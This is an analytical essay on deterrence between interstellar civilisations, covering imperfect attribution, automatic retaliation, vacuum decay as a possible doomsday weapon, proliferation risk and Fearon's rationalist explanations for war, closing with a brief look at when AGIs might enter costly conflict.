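*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers and distinguishes three kinds of error. The defender may miss a real attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. All three have occurred on Earth. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by insiders for more than a year while the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking centrifuges at one of their nuclear sites. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed a series of computer intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before discovering that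 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

The model's most important result is that one aggressive power makes all the others bolder. Suppose three neighbours are equally likely to attack and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. After an attack, each has a one-third chance of being guilty. If one neighbour becomes three times as likely to attack as each of the others, its share of the suspicion rises to three-fifths and theirs falls to one-fifth each. The other two now have less reason to expect punishment, so they become more willing to attack, which draws some suspicion away from the first. Baliga and colleagues also find that aggressive powers are more likely to be imitated, so the comet thief would do best to frame the neighbour with the worst reputation.

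In the model, a defender deters more attacks if it reduces false alarms, but better detection can deter fewer if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Waiting for too much certainty before retaliating can also weaken deterrence.

### Retaliation without a decision

Making retaliation automatic removes doubt about whether the victim would be willing to retaliate. *Colder Wars* describes a fleet that waits in deep space and listens for a regular signal from home. If the signal stops, the fleet sets off to retaliate. Because the fleet only listens, it never reveals its position.

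The essay also suggests continually launching rocks towards a rival on courses that would miss, then redirecting them if the rival attacked. A rock halfway to a star ten light years away, on course to miss by 100 AU, would need a sideways velocity change of about 85 km/s to hit. The rival would have to accept the risk that a mistaken order could redirect the rocks at it.

A signal can stop for many reasons besides an attack, such as a civil war, a broken transmitter or a decision to move. If each of two powers has a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch within a million years is 86%. That error rate is far too high for a lasting standoff, even though it would seem excellent for a human institution.

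Long distances help prevent mistaken retaliation because they give the retaliator time to check. Korhonen points out that a major drawback of nuclear deterrence, the need to keep large forces on alert, almost disappears when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive. The fleet can look at its home through a telescope, consult other fleets and wait another thousand years. If a mistaken launch also required three independent checks to fail, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would become a million times less likely. Keeping the checks independent is difficult, since a civil war at home might silence the signal, darken the cities and cut off the other fleets at the same time.

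Korhonen's reassurance does not apply within a planetary system, where lasers can strike in minutes or hours. A power whose forces might not survive a first strike there would have to launch in haste or risk being unable to launch at all.

Waiting also gives an attacker time to interfere. If it captured the transmitter and its keys, it could keep sending the heartbeat after everyone at home was dead. A fleet that waited a million years would also have to preserve its orders and the minds on board throughout.

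Even a reliable automatic system should not simply retaliate against whoever looks most suspicious. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender benefits from committing in advance to a plan for retaliation, but the best plan is not harsher after every signal. It may be milder where the evidence is especially ambiguous, and it should be harsher towards the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. An automatic system would therefore need to judge evidence well, which brings back some of the uncertainty that automation was supposed to remove.

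### Torres and Deudney

Phil Torres, writing in Nautilus in 2018, argues that deterrence would probably fail if humanity settled space. Evolution, technology and culture would make settlers in different places alien to one another, and they would stop trusting each other. No government could keep order among them, because its help would arrive years or millennia too late. Torres gives three reasons why they could not rely on retaliation instead. There could be billions of species, which would make attackers very hard to identify. Defences tend to lag behind new weapons, and a brief period of weakness could be fatal. And a power that merely feared a future attack would have a reason to strike first.

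Technological maturity largely removes the second reason, since no new weapons would appear. Only species within range count as suspects, so the total number of species matters less than it seems, though many could still be within range.

Fear is the most damaging of the three. Tan's formula assumes that a power loses nothing by waiting. If it expects to lose 40, for example because its rival may attack, that 40 is subtracted from the formula's numerator. With D at 100 and π at 0.5, the threshold falls from 102 to 22. At π = 0.9 it drops below zero, so the power would attack even if there were nothing to seize. Secure retaliatory forces help by lowering π and by making their owner less afraid.

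*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) replies that isolation should make conflict less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and their inhabitants might not care what neighbours 200 light years away were doing. It also points out that the more modest form of Torres's argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

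Milan Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, says Torres treats very different distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours across the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars resemble those ancient empires managed. Only delays of millennia or more would cause the breakdown Torres describes. Ćirković also thinks plunder would be a poor motive for war because an aggressor could find undefended stars elsewhere, though this holds only until every star within reach has an owner.

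Torres's argument drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) is mostly about the Solar System. Deudney fears armed conflict among space colonies and between them and the Earth, because attackers would have a large advantage and technology for moving asteroids could become a weapon. Distances within the Solar System are short enough for retaliation to arrive quickly, so his pessimism depends on the weapons and the politics rather than on delay.

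The Space Review objects that asteroids are far inferior to nuclear bombs as weapons, and that Deudney does not compare the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the worry to tables in *Dark Skies* that compare the violence of asteroids and nuclear weapons, but considers the tables' point estimates of limited use. If asteroids are also easier to deflect than to aim, as the earlier argument about bombardment suggests, the argument about asteroid weapons is probably the weakest part of Deudney's case.

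The fragility of space habitats is harder to dismiss, but it could either deter attacks or encourage them. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks it might keep the peace through mutual assured destruction, since a large enough hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands of people. In Tan's formula, fragile habitats raise D, which discourages attack, while fragile weapons raise π, which encourages it. Colonies that hid their weapons carefully and kept them well away from their homes would therefore be closer to the peace Cockell describes than to the war Deudney describes.

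### Witnesses and unseen neighbours

An attacker may also have to fear powers it has not attacked. Korhonen argues that anyone who saw an unprovoked attack would regard the aggressor as a threat and might strike it first. The most likely witnesses are colonies or relatives of the victim or the aggressor, who would be in touch with one another and could pass on a warning. An advanced power could also lure aggressors into traps by building decoys that look like a weak civilisation.

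However, if a successful punishment makes every witness safer, each would prefer that another carry it out. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, mentions that other researchers have applied it to strikes between civilisations. In the standard version, if a witness that acts loses half of what it gains from the punishment, the chance that at least one witness will act is 75% with two witnesses and 54% with ten. Adding witnesses can therefore make an aggressor safer, unless the witnesses have agreed in advance who will respond.

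The possibility of unseen powers further complicates the decision to strike. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assumed that everyone knew who the players were. Dam instead considers an agent that has found one neighbour and wants to survive as long as possible, but can never be sure there are no others. It can attack the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither.

In one example, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking, with a 0.99 chance of success each time, while a first strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Over three periods, an agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is better under every possible belief about unseen powers only if the agent puts the chance that one of them will act at 44.5% or less. Over 201 periods, the limit is 3.9%. Above the limit, some beliefs favour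 restraint, such as the belief that unseen powers are likely to punish agents that strike and help those that do not.

This limits how confident anyone can be that a first strike is right, but Dam does not recommend restraint. An agent with good evidence about its neighbourhood could still conclude that it should strike. Distance also restores part of the case for striking. Over seven periods, the limit on confidence rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if no unseen power is close enough to retaliate before the sixth.

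More players can make an attack safer for the attacker, so witnesses do not always add to deterrence. In another of Dam's examples, an agent's strike reveals it to a weak enemy, which attacks it before a strong enemy would. The strong enemy is then slightly less likely to find the agent still there, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. The agent can expect to survive 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing. The example depends on the agent having very particular neighbours.

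Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from unseen powers. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist, and that something has kept them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, each could assume that the other was unlikely to strike, and neither would need to strike first out of fear. But this depends on what restrains the others. Fear of punishment should make a newcomer careful too, but if only distance has prevented attacks, two close neighbours cannot count on the same restraint.

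## Weapons that would destroy both sides

Retaliation with ordinary weapons does little harm to an attacker that has already scattered its habitats. A weapon that destroyed everything within reach would avoid this problem, because nobody would need to aim it at each habitat. If even a power with a single star could build such a weapon, that power might deter a rival that owned a whole galaxy.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) lists dangers that could end a civilisation of any size, and three of them look like possible weapons that would destroy both sides. Self-replicating machines are surely possible, but a power that already has sensors on its comets can probably find them in time. Strange matter is a hypothetical dense form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone gives it a 20% chance of being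 real and thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably deal with it. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, is the most serious candidate because it has no known defence.

### How a bubble would grow

Physicists describe particles as disturbances in fields that fill all of space, and the vacuum as the state in which those fields have settled. One of them, the Higgs field, gives other fundamental particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* (2025) compares the field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back after a small push. If a deeper valley lies beyond the next hill, our vacuum is only metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances but not large ones.

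If the best current measurements are right, the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicts a vacuum state with lower energy than ours. The energy barrier between the two states would peak at a Higgs field strength of around 10^10 GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton). But the measurements are not precise enough to rule out a stable vacuum, and the theory may not hold at energies so far beyond any experiment.

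Vacuum decay would start with a small bubble of the new vacuum. Converting a region of space releases energy in proportion to its volume, while the wall around the region takes energy in proportion to its area. The total energy of a bubble of radius R is therefore

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV

where σ is the energy of each unit of wall area and ΔV is the energy released by each unit of volume. The total is highest at R = 2σ/ΔV, the critical radius. A smaller bubble loses energy by shrinking, so it disappears, and a larger one loses energy by growing.

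| Radius, as a multiple of the critical radius | Energy, as a multiple of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 |
| 3 | −27 |

At 1.5 times the critical radius, the two terms cancel. Quantum mechanics allows a bubble of that size to appear out of empty space without added energy, but the chance is tiny. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though still not for an extremely long time.

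The energy that a growing bubble releases accelerates its wall to nearly the speed of light. Anyone in its path would get almost no warning, because the wall would arrive just after the radiation that revealed it. Atoms could not exist inside, and the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse.

### Why starting one is hard

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that triggering the decay would take only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50 kg weight by one metre. This is difficult to arrange because the energy has to take the form of about 1,000 or more Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, acting together as one wave in a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

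A collision between two particles could supply the energy but would almost never produce so many bosons in the right pattern. Such collisions have already happened many times in nature. According to the 2026 essay *Destroying the universe*, the most energetic cosmic ray on record would hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator today. Present and planned accelerators are therefore safe.

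Colliding many particles at once produces a fireball, but its heat raises the energy barrier to vacuum decay. Very dense matter also hinders the decay, because particles become heavier where the Higgs field is stronger.

In Strumia's simulations, a spherical wave of about 1,000 Higgs bosons moving inwards starts vacuum decay. Strumia speculates about producing the bosons by colliding muons, heavier relatives of electrons. A Higgs boson with an energy of 10^9 GeV would travel only about 0.37 micrometres before decaying, so all the collisions would have to happen within that distance of the centre. *Destroying the universe* adds that each collision would make a boson with a definite position and direction, while the wave needs every boson to be spread around the whole sphere. Preparing such a wave would be rather like reversing an explosion.

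In a 2026 update, Strumia describes a route that may be easier. Four or more beams of electrons, all with the same polarisation, would meet at one point and create a field strong enough to pull Higgs bosons out of the vacuum. Each new boson would make more likely to appear, as happens with light in a laser. In the simulation, the weaker of two streams produced a cloud of Higgs bosons that stopped growing without starting vacuum decay, but a stream about 10% stronger did start the decay. The stronger stream used some 20 million electrons with a total energy of around 160 megajoules, about as much as in five litres of petrol.

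Each electron would need roughly seven million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. With an accelerating field of 100 million volts per metre, every accelerator would be about 500 million km long, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The beams would also have to meet within about 3 × 10^-25 metres. Strumia chose favourable settings and left out scattering and heating, so the method may not work. If it does work, a power that controlled one star would have far more energy than it needed.

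### Black holes as a trigger

Some physicists have argued that very small black holes could start vacuum decay because they are extremely hot. Recent calculations make this look unlikely.

In *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, Geller and Telem (2026) find that a bubble wall thrown out at high speed by a small black hole loses most of its energy as radiation before it can cross the energy barrier. Without this loss, a fast enough wall should be able to cross. They studied only spherical bubbles with thin walls and do not rule out other ways of producing a bubble.

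Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov use a different method and a simplified field in *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026). In their model, the chance of decay is roughly e^(−F), where F depends on the size of the hole and on g, which measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. If g² is 0.1, F is 910 in empty space and 480 near a hole of the most effective size. The hole therefore raises the chance of decay from about one in 10^395 to about one in 10^208, which is still far too small to matter. They explain that the heat from a very small hole spreads out too quickly to form a large enough bubble.

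*Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also finds only a weak effect. Unlike Gazizov and colleagues, it finds that the smallest holes have no effect at all. Astronomers could refute the original argument by finding one small black hole near the end of its life, since that hole would already have destroyed us if the argument were right.

*Destroying the universe* estimates that to make such a hole, an accelerator using existing methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. A weak power could not build such an accelerator, and its rivals would have tens of thousands of years to notice the attempt.

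### What physicists think

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that drew 20 replies from a list of 105 physicists with relevant expertise. The first question was how likely it is that our vacuum is only metastable, and the mean answer was 45.6%. Seven physicists answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven answered 10% or less, and many of them expected unknown physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six answered 50%, often to show that they thought nobody could know.

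Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, five answered between 90% and 100%, one answered 10%, and another answered 50%.

The paper reports a mean of 18.8% for this question, which is too low for those answers. The five highest answers and the two in the middle add up to at least 510 percentage points, so the mean of the 20 replies must be at least 25.5%. The reported standard deviation of 42 points is also impossible with a mean of 18.8% on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers were so far apart that neither mean describes what many of the physicists believed.

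Four of those who answered zero argued that vacuum decay would have happened already if anything could trigger it. The fact that it hasn't is good evidence that simple collisions can't trigger it, but much weaker evidence that carefully arranged beams can't, because by Strumia's estimate a thousand cosmic rays have never met at one point with enough energy. Those at the other extreme argued that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything that physics allows. But physics also allows things that nobody can bring about, such as the pieces of a broken glass jumping back together.

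The survey's sample is small and self-selected. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to give lower estimates. On the other hand, 17 of the 20 respondents had published work on vacuum decay, and people who study a possibility may take it more seriously than their colleagues do. The survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion among physicists, and Stone and colleagues present it that way.

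### Where the estimate of 25% comes from

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%, by combining two routes.

| Route | Chance that the vacuum is metastable in this way | Chance of triggering decay if so | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field | 70% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

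The 15% combines a 10% chance that someone could engineer the right Higgs wave with a 6% chance that someone could trigger decay with small black holes. The 6% is the product of a 20% chance that small black holes trigger decay at all and a 30% chance that, if they do, someone could make them. If the two routes in the table are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%.

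Most of this total comes from quantum gravity, where we know least. String theory, the best-known attempt at a theory of quantum gravity, predicts a vast number of metastable vacuums. Nobody knows how to trigger decay between them, and the essay's 20% is only a guess. Halving that guess would reduce the total to about 17%, while dropping the black-hole route entirely would reduce it only to about 22%.

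The electron beams could raise the estimate, because the essay's argument against engineering a Higgs wave is mainly about muons. Until someone does the full calculation, the 25% is best read as a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

### Bargaining with a doomsday weapon

Suppose a weak power can trigger vacuum decay. In the earlier example of the attack condition, the attack stops being worthwhile once qL, the chance of retaliation times the loss it would cause, reaches 30. If the attacker values its survival at 10,000, a hundred times its present resources, a 0.3% chance that the victim will use the weapon is enough to deter it.

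Retaliation would also have fewer ways to fail, because a bubble destroys any attacker within range and the victim no longer has to identify or reach it. If each of the three remaining conditions still has a 0.9 chance of being met, the chance of retaliation rises from the earlier 0.59 to 0.73.

The threat deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it. A power about to lose everything might well use the weapon, even though doing so would also kill its own surviving colonies and every neutral neighbour. Nobody would expect it to use the weapon over the loss of 5% of its territory, so an attacker could take 5%, wait, and then take another 5%.

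A threatened power could create a small risk of disaster instead of threatening certain destruction. For example, it might connect the weapon to a machine that has a slight chance of firing it each day until the attacker withdraws. Suppose the two sides are fighting over something worth 5 to each. If the strong side values its survival at 10,000, it should accept a risk of no more than 0.05% to get its way. If the weak side values its survival at only 1,000, it can accept up to 0.5%. The side with less to lose can hold out longer, so a doomsday weapon could give a weak power a lot of bargaining power.

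A weak power able to start vacuum decay could use the threat to make demands as well as to protect itself. A stronger neighbour that expected years of blackmail would have a reason to attack before the weapon was ready. The electron accelerators would be an easy target, because structures hundreds of millions of kilometres long could not move out of a laser's path. The weak power might therefore have enough energy to start vacuum decay but be unable to protect the accelerators.

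The agent also could not prove that the weapon worked by testing it. Technologically mature rivals would agree on the physics, so showing them the accelerators running at low power might be enough, but this would also reveal where to attack the accelerators.

Some attackers would not be deterred. Stone thinks the most likely reason for starting a galaxy-ending disaster is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. An agent with that aim might count the destruction as a gain, which would make L negative. If it could build the weapon itself, it would not need to threaten anyone.

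### Risk that grows with the number of holders

Each power that holds the weapon adds to the chance that someone will use it, whether by accident or on purpose. If that chance is one in a million per power per century, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 powers will use the weapon within 100,000 years. To keep the total risk below 1% for a billion years, each of the 1,000 powers would have to keep its risk to about one in a trillion per century.

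Each power might still have good reason to want the weapon. Suppose that it removes a one in 10,000 chance per century of being conquered and adds a one in a million chance per century of disaster for everyone. Any single power would seem much safer with the weapon. But if 1,000 powers acquire it, each faces a one in 1,000 chance of disaster per century, ten times the risk of conquest that the weapon removed.

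These figures apply only if it is possible to trigger vacuum decay. If the chance of that is 25%, the 63% risk falls to about 16%, and the risk can never exceed 25%, however many powers there are.

These estimates also depend on the powers acting independently and the risk never falling. If all 1,000 powers used copies of the same decision-making system, and the copies always made the same choices, the total risk might be close to that of one power, about 0.1% over 1,000 centuries. If each power's risk started at one in a million per century but fell by 1% every century, the chance that any of the 1,000 powers would ever use the weapon would be about 10%, whereas with a constant risk it would approach certainty over time.

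### Stone's case for supervised expansion

Stone argues that settling other stars will probably doom the long-term future because of this accumulation. Spreading out protects a civilisation from supernovae and asteroid impacts, but it also creates many independent powers, any one of which could start a disaster that destroys them all. For a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems, Stone puts the chance of this eventually happening at effectively 100%. If each system had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, 100 million systems would produce about one a year.

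Stone bases this conclusion on more than vacuum decay, listing other dangers and expecting more than half of all such dangers to be undiscovered. A mature civilisation would know which dangers were real. But settlers could leave long before anyone reached maturity, and would then be hard to call back.

Stone proposes delaying interstellar missions until a system of government is ready to go with them. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every route to disaster, watch any activity that might lead to one and have the power to intervene. It would also have to include any new alien civilisation. Stone admits that this has "very authoritarian vibes", and suggests that people could instead expand only into virtual worlds and use the rest of space for gathering resources.

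Monitoring might not have to be so intrusive. If vacuum decay requires accelerators larger than a planet's orbit, inspectors could look for those and ignore nearly everything else. Machines that travelled with the settlers could do this from the start, without waiting years for instructions from home. Monitoring would be much harder if a small device could trigger decay. *Destroying the universe* also concludes that completely unregulated settlement would be unwise if anyone can trigger decay, but unlike Stone, it does not treat disaster as nearly certain.

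A reader commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* argued that backups spread across space would make local damage temporary, as long as enough matter survived elsewhere to rebuild. Stone agreed, but doubted that anything could protect a civilisation if aliens started vacuum decay.

### How far the destruction would spread

Sandberg points out in *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* that even vacuum decay is "only a local problem", because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions away too fast for the bubble to reach them. But a bubble that started today could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away, so expansion would not protect rivals who share a galaxy.

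*Destroying the universe* includes a model of how many galaxies would survive. Settlers spread out from one galaxy at the speed of light, and some galaxies trigger vacuum decay as soon as the settlers arrive. A bubble destroys another galaxy only if the journey from the starting point to the trigger, and from there to that galaxy, is shorter than the greatest distance light can ever cover. If r is a galaxy's distance as a fraction of that limit, and N is the expected number of triggers within it, the galaxy survives with probability

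exp(−N(1 − r²)/8)

Averaging this over all the galaxies within the limit gives the share that survive.

| Expected number of triggers | Share of galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

When there are many triggers, the surviving share is about 12/N, so it falls much more slowly than the chance that nobody ever uses the weapon. Most of the survivors are near the outer edge, where the settlers have stayed ahead of the bubbles.

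Slower settlers would do far worse. If building a trigger took a million years in each galaxy, settlers would have to travel at about 99.99% of the speed of light to stay ahead of the bubbles. At 0.9c, they would stay ahead only if the settlers in every galaxy waited at least 1.5 billion years after settlement. Otherwise the bubbles would catch the outermost settlers, and the share of survivors would fall exponentially with the number of triggers.

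Escape would also weaken the weapon as a deterrent. A power that had sent settlers beyond the reach of any bubble would have less to lose from vacuum decay at home. If it cared mainly about those settlers, the threat might not stop it from attacking.

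## Why rational agents might still fight

An attack can be profitable and still be a mistake, because the attacker might have gained more by threatening to attack to get a deal. In the earlier example of the attack condition, attacking was worth 30 to the attacker and bargaining only 10. But the defender owned 100 and had a 0.6 chance of losing it all, so it should have been willing to give up as much as 60 for peace. Any transfer between 30 and 60 would have been better than war for both sides. If the attacker could get only 10, something must have kept the two sides from reaching a better deal.

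Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the central puzzle about war is why rational states fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Showing that one state expected to gain by fighting does not explain why they failed to agree.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them a and b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any peaceful division in which

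p − a < A's share < p + b

With p at 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, this bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is always a + b, so a more costly war leaves more room for agreement. Strong defences can therefore help keep the peace even if attack remains profitable.

A deal within the range need not be fair. If A can make a single final demand and knows how much B would lose by fighting, it will ask for just under 0.7, and B will accept. Peace through bargaining may require one side to give tribute, and a side that grows weaker can expect to give more.

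Fearon considers three things that could prevent a deal. The sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, or the prize may be impossible to divide. He finds indivisible prizes the least convincing explanation, because states can usually add side payments or take turns.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war, because the sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the example, A would expect 0.6 from the lottery instead of 0.5 from war, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.3.

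A lottery also works for agents that like to gamble. If each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole, A will not give up war for less than 71% of the prize and B will not give it up for less than 55%. No division satisfies both, but the lottery does. However, whoever loses the lottery can still start the war. Technological maturity does not remove this problem, though the problem matters little for matter and energy, which are easy to divide.

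### Hidden strength

The two sides can find the bargaining range only if they roughly agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.6. The range disappears whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of war, which here is 0.2.

Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so any disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason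 to believe its claims, and revealing its war plans would have made them less likely to work.

War can also result when both sides agree on the odds of winning but A does not know how costly war would be for B. Let p be 0.6 again, and suppose war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3. B would let A have up to 0.7 if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.3. B would therefore accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. A demand for 0.9 gains A more if B's cost is high but leads to war, which is worth 0.5 to A, if B's cost is low. The larger demand is better for A whenever A thinks B's cost is more likely to be high than low. If A puts the chance of a high cost at 60%, it will rationally accept a 40% risk of war.

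B cannot remove this risk by announcing that it would lose little in a war, because it would gain from saying the same thing if it would lose a lot. In July 1914, German leaders received several warnings that Russia would fight over Serbia, but gave them little weight because they expected Russia to bluster. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, partly because they create a real danger of war.

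Rational agents might still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Technological maturity makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because rivals could still hide the size of their forces and how much loss they would tolerate. The secrecy that protects retaliatory forces also makes miscalculation more likely.

Better information does not always favour peace. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it grew more certain that he wanted more than it would concede. Private information also does not explain long wars well, since the sides learn about each other by fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

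*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war, and a lasting standoff would have to survive many such crises.

### When power is about to shift

Two sides can also fight when they know everything about each other. Suppose A would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war today, but its chance will soon rise to 0.8 and stay there. War costs each side 0.1. B can expect 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting now. After the shift, A can expect 0.7 from fighting and will not accept less, so B will get at most 0.3. A would promise B more than that for peace today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong.

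The most A can do is hand over everything while it is still weak. Let δ be how much B values the next period relative to this one. If B gets the whole prize for one period and 0.3 in every later period, the average value of peace to B is

1 − 0.7δ

This is less than 0.5 if δ is greater than about 0.71. B then attacks, even though neither side is hostile and both would be better off with a binding agreement. As Fearon notes, fear of the peace terms it will have to accept is enough to make B attack, even if B does not fear a later attack by A.

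When both sides are very patient, Powell's general condition implies that war follows in this example if the shift in the odds (0.4) is greater than the combined cost of war (0.2). If A could keep its odds from rising above 0.6, B would have no reason to attack. A rising power may therefore gain by giving away some of the sources of its future strength.

Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid, but how rapid they must be depends on how patient the sides are. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 over T years, and B discounts the future at a rate r per year. Even if A hands over everything while it grows, B does best to attack at once if rT is less than about 0.34. If B discounts the future by 0.1% a year, it does best to attack when the rise will take less than about 340 years. If B discounts by one part in ten million a year, the limit is about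 3.4 million years. Very patient agents could therefore go to war over shifts too slow to worry any human government.

Maturity ends the shifts in power that come from new inventions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, where such shifts could be very large. Uneven growth would remain a danger after maturity. Maturity therefore weakens this cause of war, but removes it only once expansion has stopped or the powers can make binding agreements.

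Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the worked case, war solves it because the winner takes everything. If B's attack only damaged A, and A later recovered, B would face the same problem again. Preventive war is therefore less attractive where defences make a decisive victory unlikely, unless B can slow A's growth for long enough to make the war worthwhile.

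### First strikes and step-by-step concessions

Power can also shift merely because one side waits. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.45 chance if B does. If war causes each side losses worth 0.1 of what is at stake, A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.65 of the stakes, and B only if A gets at most 0.55. No division meets both conditions, so no agreement can last unless someone enforces it. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 0.3, exceeds the combined losses from war, here 0.2.

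The prospect of future dealings may not restrain either side, because the victim of a successful strike may not survive to punish it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every agreement, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks these advantages are more likely to narrow the range of possible agreements and make other causes of war more dangerous.

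Technologically mature agents still have an incentive to strike first if surprise makes the best weapons more effective, as it might with lasers between neighbouring stars. The advantage of striking first should be much smaller between two galaxies whose agents have already dispersed.

Concessions can shift power too. If B gives up territory, it may be weaker in the next round and have to give up more. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which this never leads to war as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. B keeps conceding because each demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War becomes possible when a single concession would change the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. A mature power could therefore lose much of what it owned without a war.

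### The cost of staying armed

Most bargaining models assume that war destroys resources and that keeping the peace requires no spending. Powell also considers two sides that have to keep spending to deter each other. If both are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of their total resources than they spend on deterrence. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

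Two equal powers in a lasting standoff might each be able to produce 100 but give up 30 to stay dispersed, as in the earlier example, so peace gives each of them 70. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of everything, and each side had an even chance of winning what was left and never having to disperse again. War would then be worth 100(1 − d) to each of them, so both would prefer it to the standoff if it destroyed less than 30%.

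A much smaller military budget could have the same effect over a long enough period. If each side spends 1% of its output on defence for a billion years, it spends ten times as much as it would on a war that consumed its entire output for a million years. Maturity therefore preserves this cause of war and may strengthen it, because mature powers can expect to pay for deterrence for a very long time.

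However, the argument assumes that one side would win the war and could then stop defending itself, which is unlikely if attacks on prepared powers nearly always fail. Both sides would prefer to disarm together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

### Commitments that clash

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extend Fearon's list to advanced AI systems, which might be able to inspect one another's code or build successors that are bound to keep a treaty. They define costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than some other possible outcome. They argue informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents can end up there in only three ways:

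- Private information that the agents cannot or will not disclose.
- An inability to commit to a peaceful settlement. This includes prizes that the sides can neither divide nor allocate by a lottery.
- Miscoordination, in which a peaceful settlement is available but the agents fail to reach it.

In one implausible case, all sides settle into a worse arrangement than they could have had. In another, an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears that others will punish it for cooperating.

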